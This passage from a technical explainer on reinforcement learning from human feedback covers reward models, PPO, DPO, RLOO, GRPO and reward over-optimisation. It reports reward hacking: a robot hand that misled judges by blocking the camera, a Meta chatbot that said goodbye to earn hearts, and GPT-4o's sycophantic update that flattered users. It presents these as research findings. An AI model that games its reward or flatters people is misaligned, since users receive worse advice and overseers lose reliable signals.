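Recommender systems mostly developed in parallel. YouTube's engineers were training a policy on watch time at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues were preparing OpenAI's first language experiments, but the OpenAI team did not build on YouTube's work. They cited one paper on recommending products, but only as a source of Amazon reviews. The closest link was in translation, where the eBay team compared its task to learning from clicks on advertisements. Like YouTube's engineers, the team had to learn from logs in which an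 older system had chosen everything. Later, the recommender system OneRec adopted a training algorithm from language models.

### Preference reward models in 2026

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model's judgements for harmlessness. Developers who do this need fewer people to compare harmful replies. Bai and colleagues had warned their workers about upsetting content in that task.

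By 2026, developers could choose from several kinds of reward for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes between human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as sources of reward for reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. When such a check is available, a preference model adds little information about correctness. This is consistent with Askell and colleagues' 2021 finding that learning from comparisons helped little with code.

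Developers usually want more than correctness. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is twice as long and hard to read. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, citing 2026 work by Microsoft and Xiaomi, notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency, or the length of the answer or the reasoning. A preference reward model can learn such qualities from examples without anyone having to define them, so human comparisons are useful even in tasks with an automatic check.

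Rubrics are a more direct alternative to preference reward models, because they also cover open-ended requests. A rubric for a letter of complaint might require it to state the problem, request a specific remedy and stay polite. A language model judges each point, and a program combines the results into one reward. Developers can read and change the criteria, which is difficult with a reward model that has learned its standards from thousands of comparisons. But somebody again has to write down the criteria, as with the backflip reward of 2017, and the reward depends heavily on how well the language model applies them.

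## Policy optimisation and staying close to the starting model

A reward, whether from a reward model, an automatic check or a rubric, only rates what a policy has already done. A separate algorithm has to change the policy so that it gets higher rewards. Language-model developers took their first such algorithms from work on simulated robots. These algorithms limit how much the policy changes in one update. Developers then added a second limit on how far the model moves from its starting point over all of training.

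### Policy gradients

Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a question about removing a wine stain. It gives a vague answer half the time (reward 0), a correct one 30% of the time (reward 1) and a thorough one 20% of the time (reward 2). Its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7.

A policy gradient algorithm has the model write some answers, then subtracts the average reward from the reward of each one. This gives the answers' advantages: −0.7 for the vague answer, 0.3 for the correct one and 1.3 for the thorough one. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters in the direction

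average of A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) equals ∇π/π in the COACH formula. It is the direction that makes the answer more probable. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer and the algorithm takes a step of size 1, the probabilities change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

In practice, an algorithm sees only a sample of answers, so its estimate of the direction is noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise. Without a baseline, the update would push up the probability of every sampled answer with a positive reward, including the mediocre ones. In a task with many steps, the baseline is the expected return from the current state, and many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate it.

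### Limiting each update

The gradient is reliable only for small changes to the policy. For a robot, one reason is that the advantages were estimated from situations the old policy got into. If the table-wiping arm learns to sweep much faster, it may knock over glasses and spill water on the table, and its old attempts contain no information about wet tables.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much this can matter. They estimate the new policy's return as if it visited the same states as the old one, and prove that

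true return ≥ estimated return − C × D, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the largest advantage and D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum of p log(p/q)

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is about 39,600 times ε, the largest absolute advantage, so an algorithm that kept the theoretical guarantee of improvement could take only tiny steps. The practical method, TRPO, instead maximises the estimated return while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a fixed limit. TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk with little tuning.

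TRPO's constraint is complicated to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a simpler rule. PPO looks at the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If a motor command had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective when the advantage is positive, nor does lowering it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit is one-sided. If an update has cut the probability of a good command to 0.07, the full gradient still pushes it back up. The gradient is also uncapped when a bad command has become much more probable, which is why OneRec needed an extra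 limit.

Clipping lets PPO make several passes over the same batch of attempts. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 20% gave an average of 0.82, while a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy gave 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the score on the Half-Cheetah task was far below that of a random policy.

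### The KL penalty

PPO compares the new policy with the one that produced the latest batch, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. If ten updates each raise a token's probability by 20%, the token becomes more than six times as probable. The KL penalty for language models instead compares the policy with the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning and typically stays the same throughout training.

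Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and a policy without the penalty may settle on a single high-reward answer. A robot that starts from random behaviour has no skills for the penalty to preserve.

For each request, training aims to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

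where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each answer y. If the policy has raised an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithm is 1.39. With β at 0.5, a reward of 2 shrinks to 1.31.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

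where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. For the wine-stain question, it gives these probabilities:

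| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Thorough | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |

For β = 1, the three unnormalised values are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. They add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each by Z gives the column in the table.

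The best policy only reweights the reference model, so an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero. Adding the same constant to all three rewards does not change the best policy, because it multiplies Z and every exponential by the same factor. It is therefore harmless here that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

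A reward model with a KL penalty defines one optimal policy, even in language, where Lambert and colleagues think a goal often has no definite best solution. People may still not like what that policy does. The policy is hard to compute in practice because its normalising constant, Z, is a sum over every possible answer.

### One answer as one choice

The wine-stain example treats a whole answer as a single action. When developers apply PPO to language models, they usually treat each token as an action, but the reward model's score is given only at the last token. Earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating each token as an action is therefore unnecessary. Adding a token to a text has a completely predictable result, so the task reduces to a bandit problem, in which the model gets a request, makes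 one choice and receives one reward.

When a language model is trained as InstructGPT was, its answer doesn't affect the next request, so a new policy faces the same situations as the old one. This removes the problem that motivated TRPO, which remains for robots and recommenders because changing their policy also changes the situations they face.

The simplification loses information. One score for a 300-token answer doesn't show which sentence was wrong, and it doesn't account for what the user does next. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a restaurant for Friday without saying how many people are coming. A reply that guesses may look more helpful than one that asks, and only the following turns would show that asking was better. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that treating each answer as a separate problem misdescribes real conversations,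 which have many turns.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the exact solution without computing Z. The rearranged formula expresses an answer's reward through the best policy's probabilities plus β log Z, and Z is the same for every answer to a given request. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts what is left into the usual loss for a reward model:

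loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))

where y₁ is the answer the person preferred, y₂ is the other one and σ is the logistic function. DPO adjusts the policy to make this loss small. There is no separate reward model, because β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) takes its place as an implicit reward. In the table's column for β = 1, it is log(0.53/0.20) = 0.97 for the thorough answer and log(0.29/0.30) = −0.03 for the correct one. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between their original rewards.

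Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted probability of every preference is 0.5. Each comparison then pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down, and the push is stronger when the implicit rewards rank the two answers wrongly. A simpler version of the method without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

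Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can also fall when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers nobody has compared. Some researchers add a term to the loss to keep the preferred answer probable.

DPO needs no critic and doesn't require the model to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

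### Contrastive preference learning

DPO's cancellation works because both answers respond to the same request. Two clips of a robot usually begin in different situations, and later situations depend on earlier actions. To avoid this problem, Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge clips by the sum of the optimal advantages, which measure how each action compares with what the best policy would do, rather than by total reward. For example, a table-wiping arm might move towards the last crumb in one clip and away from it in another, without reaching it in either. If the only reward is for collecting the crumb, both clips have a total reward of zero, but a person would prefer the first.

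If the objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, a known result links this advantage to the best policy's probabilities:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where α is the size of the bonus. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) replaces the advantages in the preference formula with these logarithms and fits the policy directly. Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives the actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.20. If it gives those in the second clip 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.05. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. The team shows that DPO is a special case in which each clip has one step and both start from the same state.

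With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions. The team therefore gives the rejected clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time. When the policy received exact positions and the data had one comparison for every two clips, CPL did best on five of the six tasks. With images and the same kind of comparisons, it did about as well as a method that learned a reward and then used reinforcement learning, but it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. PPO with a KL penalty was not consistently better than CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of practice, and it was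 very sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

The preference labels in those tests came from a program that estimated optimal advantages, so they matched CPL's assumption. With 100 or 500 real human comparisons on simulated walking and hopping, CPL beat the reward-learning method on three data sets and did much worse on the fourth (48 points against 72). Before running CPL on the human data, the team trained a network on the human answers and used it to label many more pairs. CPL therefore relied on a learned preference model in these tests, although that model compares whole clips and doesn't reward single actions.

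### Simpler reinforcement learning

DPO drops reinforcement learning, while Ahmadian and colleagues asked whether a simpler form of it would be enough. PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. If the whole answer is treated as one action, REINFORCE can do without the critic and use the running average of past rewards as its baseline.

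Sampling several answers to the same request gives a better baseline. For each answer, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the others as the baseline. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the last one's baseline is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67, and its advantage is 3 − 1.67 = 1.33. The advantages of the others are −1.33, 0 and 0. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

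The team trained models with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with reference texts. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per request | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
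| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

In training on language models, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the reward. In the 2017 experiments on simulated robots, training without any limit on the size of updates had gone very badly. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model, which has already been fine-tuned and puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so very large updates are rare.

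The results are good evidence that simpler methods can work, but they probably exaggerate PPO's weakness. PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, so this PPO run may have gone wrong. In the summary task, PPO was one point ahead of DPO, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found it four points behind. Differences of this size may depend on tuning.

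DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that OneRec adapted. Unlike RLOO, GRPO includes each answer in its own baseline, so the four answers in the example get advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1 before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. These are RLOO's advantages divided by 4/3. The original version of GRPO also uses PPO's clipping. GRPO never uses a critic, but it avoids an estimated reward model only when an automatic check supplies the reward, so *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* is only partly right to describe it as a method without one.

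### Fresh answers or fixed comparisons

DPO normally trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it is an offline method. PPO, RLOO and GRPO train on answers newly generated by the current policy. Researchers disagree about whether, and why, these new answers are worth the extra computation.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a policy directly on human comparisons and optimising it against a learned reward model lead to the same policy under ideal assumptions, namely that the policy and the reward model can express the same preferences and the optimisation is exact. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so its scores for new answers can't add information about what people want.

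Their experiments on Reddit summaries gave a different result. Both routes used DPO's loss and differed only in their data. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original human comparisons picked the best and worst. Training on these pairs gave a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, with GPT-4o as the judge. The advantage remained when both versions took the same number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of posts for online training barely helped, so the quantity of new text does not explain the advantage.

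Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. The same comparisons can therefore train a reward model more reliably than a policy, and online training only has to find a policy that scores well under that simple reward model. They tested two cases in which judging should be about as hard as writing. Online training gained at most about one point on two-word summaries. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE, which requires knowing the reference summary, although another pass of offline training still raised the score slightly. Both results fit the explanation, but two-word summaries also leave little room for any method to improve.

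In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model wrote new answers. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The reward came from an automatic check for mathematics and from a reward model for ordinary chat requests.

| Training | When the model that writes answers is updated | Mathematics problems solved | Chat comparisons won, GPT-4o as judge |
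|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Fresh answers made a large difference, especially for chat, but the choice between DPO and GRPO made little. Less fresh answers also worked in mathematics, where the score was 58.9% when the model that wrote them was updated only every 100 steps, though the team found this interval too unstable for chat. Online DPO on chat requests alone cut the mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

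Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "online". *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner limited to comparisons of the starting model's answers can need exponentially more data than one that gets new comparisons of its current answers. This doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem, because each new comparison in the 2026 paper brings new information from a judge. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, a reward model fitted to the old comparisons supplied all the new labels.

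In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also attributes much of the benefit to a separate preference model. Zhang's method trains such a model and transfers what it has learned to the policy offline. The method performed about as well as repeated rounds of DPO with 42% less training time. If this holds for other models and tasks, the lack of a separate preference model, which was DPO's original attraction, is also one of its main weaknesses.

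A model's own (on-policy) answers are not always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports training three models with DPO in two rounds, each round using either the model's own answers or answers from elsewhere. Llama 3 learned more from its own answers. Phi-2, a small model, learned more from outside answers in both rounds, and Zephyr benefited from its own only after a round with outside ones. This is probably because a weak model rarely writes anything good enough to learn from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes more generally that online preference training can use only what the learner produces. However, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that on-policy answers become crucial when the best policy is far from the reference model, because the old data then contain few answers like those the policy should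 give.

Cost can also determine whether a team trains online or offline. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, for which online training is expensive. A fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in total, which the team used for offline DPO. New attempts are also expensive for a robot arm, whereas a chat model can write thousands of new answers in parallel.

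## When the policy exploits the reward model

Optimising a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which made the people judging the clips think it had grasped the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

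The reward model may have been accurate here. It predicted that people would approve of these clips, and they did, so the mistake was the judges'. A reward model makes a mistake when it gives a high score to behaviour that people would reject if they saw it. New comparisons can correct the reward model's mistakes, because people see the behaviour and reject it, but not the judges' mistakes, because people shown the same clips from the same angle would approve again.

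### How training finds the errors

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its comparisons, and training moves the policy away from such behaviour. Take the question about the wine stain again, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the vague, correct and thorough answers. Suppose that one time in a thousand, the reference model just writes "This always works!" twenty times. Nobody has ever compared such an answer. The reward model gives it a 10, because confident answers did well in the comparisons, but it is really worth 0. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β then gives these results:

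| Policy | Share of "This always works!" | Average score from the reward model | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| β = 4 | 1.0% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| β = 2 | 8.8% | 1.82 | 0.94 |
| β = 1 | 88.7% | 9.03 | 0.15 |

As the penalty weakens, true quality rises a little and then collapses while the reward model's score keeps climbing, a pattern called over-optimisation. Testing the reward model beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem, because a sample of 100 answers from the reference model has a 90% chance of containing none of this kind. The Pong rallies of 2017 came about in a similar way.

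### Over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and having labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation grew stronger, labellers liked the summaries less while the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

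The team also looked for specific errors that a policy could exploit. One test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a summary of such a story makes it worse, but the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave the longer version a higher score about two-thirds of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only a quarter of the time. However, the larger model did worse when the summary was just the post's title. It scored the title written twice above the title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

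Hand-written measures have the same weakness. When the team optimised summaries for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward. ROUGE agreed with labellers 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate people. On summaries from a model trained with feedback, its agreement was about 50%, no better than chance, while the learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

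### The scaling laws

Measuring these curves in detail would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

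They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first and b how fast the reward model's errors take over. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gains 1 point at d = 2, its peak, and is back where it started at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers per request and the return to zero at about 24 million. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted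 the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones brought no improvement. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points.

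Random noise in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. If the noise follows a bell curve and varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be systematically wrong about unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may always be better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

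Their results also weaken the case for the KL penalty. With the penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not a higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The team warn that this result may depend on their settings. But it makes sense, because the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, not on whether the reward model scores an answer correctly.

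These experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they measure only the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the robot hand as an example of what their set-up leaves out. They also think the laws may fail for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

DPO does without a separate reward model but can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

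### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point and learns from M comparisons, then

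gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to any one request. The reasoning behind the second limit is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. The most it can do is choose the best of those that suit the request, and the best of a large group improves very slowly as the group grows. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

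The formula suggests that K, the distance a policy is allowed to move, should grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger K may lead the policy to over-optimise.

To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then found the best result each proxy could achieve by choosing among 8,192 answers per request. A curve based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation, far more than one based on M or √M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fit just as well, so the evidence for the exact shape is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish sharply. The experiment also used no human labels, and it selected answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy.

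In this theory, quality levels off but never falls. The ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer nobody has compared gets an average score. Real networks extrapolate instead. The ideal model would have given "This always works!" a harmless average score instead of a 10.

### Fresh labels and several reward models

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar answers, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of them as they appear. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this could help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The total gain is

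k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

so new labels add b·d·log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. Later evidence points the same way, though. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement.

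*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that makes small, repeated updates to the reward model during training, using information from inside the policy. These updates can help the reward model keep up as the policy's writing changes, but finding out what people would think of a new kind of answer still requires asking them.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which their scores disagree. Suppose three models score the thorough answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and "This always works!" 10, 1 and −2. Averaging the scores, as Christiano and colleagues did, isn't always enough, because here the second answer still wins by 3 to 2. If the program uses the lowest score instead, the thorough answer wins. Ensembles help only if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned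 that longer is better, and then they will all score the wrong answer highly. Aouad and colleagues describe ensembles as a way to reduce over-optimisation, but they cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. This works well if accuracy on a fixed test predicts the quality of the policy. It did in Lee and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, but the results for language are less encouraging.

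*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 requests, most of them from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. For most requests, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test covers facts, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. Another part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a reward model should not strongly favour red over green.

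The team first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the language model Tulu. Scores on the benchmark predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained Tulu with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on standard tests. DPO on the same kind of preference data raised its average to 60.3.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
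|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, both data sets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, Tulu's data, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, only the other data set | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct, both data sets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at choosing among finished answers, but it was almost useless for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its starting point, Llama Instruct, a relative of Tulu with different post-training. Reward models that started from Tulu and had seen similar requests all produced policies scoring about 60, whether their own benchmark score was 50 or 69. Excluding the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's score is about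 −0.7. This figure mostly reflects which models the team chose to test, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation among top models for the first version of RewardBench.

The difference between best-of-16 sampling and PPO fits how over-optimisation works. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves only 1.8 units of KL divergence from the starting model, and every candidate is something that model would write anyway. PPO can move much further and produce answers that the benchmark doesn't contain. The table may overstate PPO's performance, because the team reported the best version saved during each run, which hides any decline after the peak.

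A benchmark can rule out a bad reward model but can't identify the best one for a given policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out a verdict instead of giving a number. It treats the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it as well established, and compares reward models by training policies on their preferences.

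### Training on users' reactions

Once millions of people use a chat assistant, its developers have data on what users do after each reply, much like the data a recommender system collects. This data costs little to collect and comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve. But the errors become harder to separate, because the same people now use the assistant and judge its replies.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment of this kind at Meta, inspired by recommender systems. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning to the service. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of Love reactions on the first day was associated with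 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

Researchers trained a reward model on a million chatbot replies to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. For ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained on hearts, they compared the model's average score with the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that the model could help decide which versions to release.

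Next, they trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three rewards: helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (weighted 0.3) and predicted hearts, whose weight differed between versions. Each version then answered at least a million real messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
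| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Visible reward hacking | No | No | Yes |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Replies became more cheerful but scored worse on safety, partly because users rarely give hearts to a refusal, even a justified one.

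The policy exploited the reward by saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. A good conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart, but the policy learned to produce the goodbye. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another example, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

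The correlation of 0.95 did not protect against exploitation, because it was measured on chatbots that had not been trained to earn hearts. In conversations with those chatbots, a goodbye was usually a sign that the conversation had gone well.

The rewards for helpfulness and safety limited the damage but did not prevent it. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of requests, so a reply that earned a high score for hearts did not also have to be helpful. Han and colleagues suggest counting the predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Some recommender systems already use a similar condition, such as GenRec's relevance check. An extra reward term like this helps only against problems people have anticipated, and only until the policy exploits errors in that term too.

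A language model also has more freedom to exploit a reward than a recommender does, because it can write whatever sentence the reward model scores most highly, while YouTube's policy can only choose among existing videos.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

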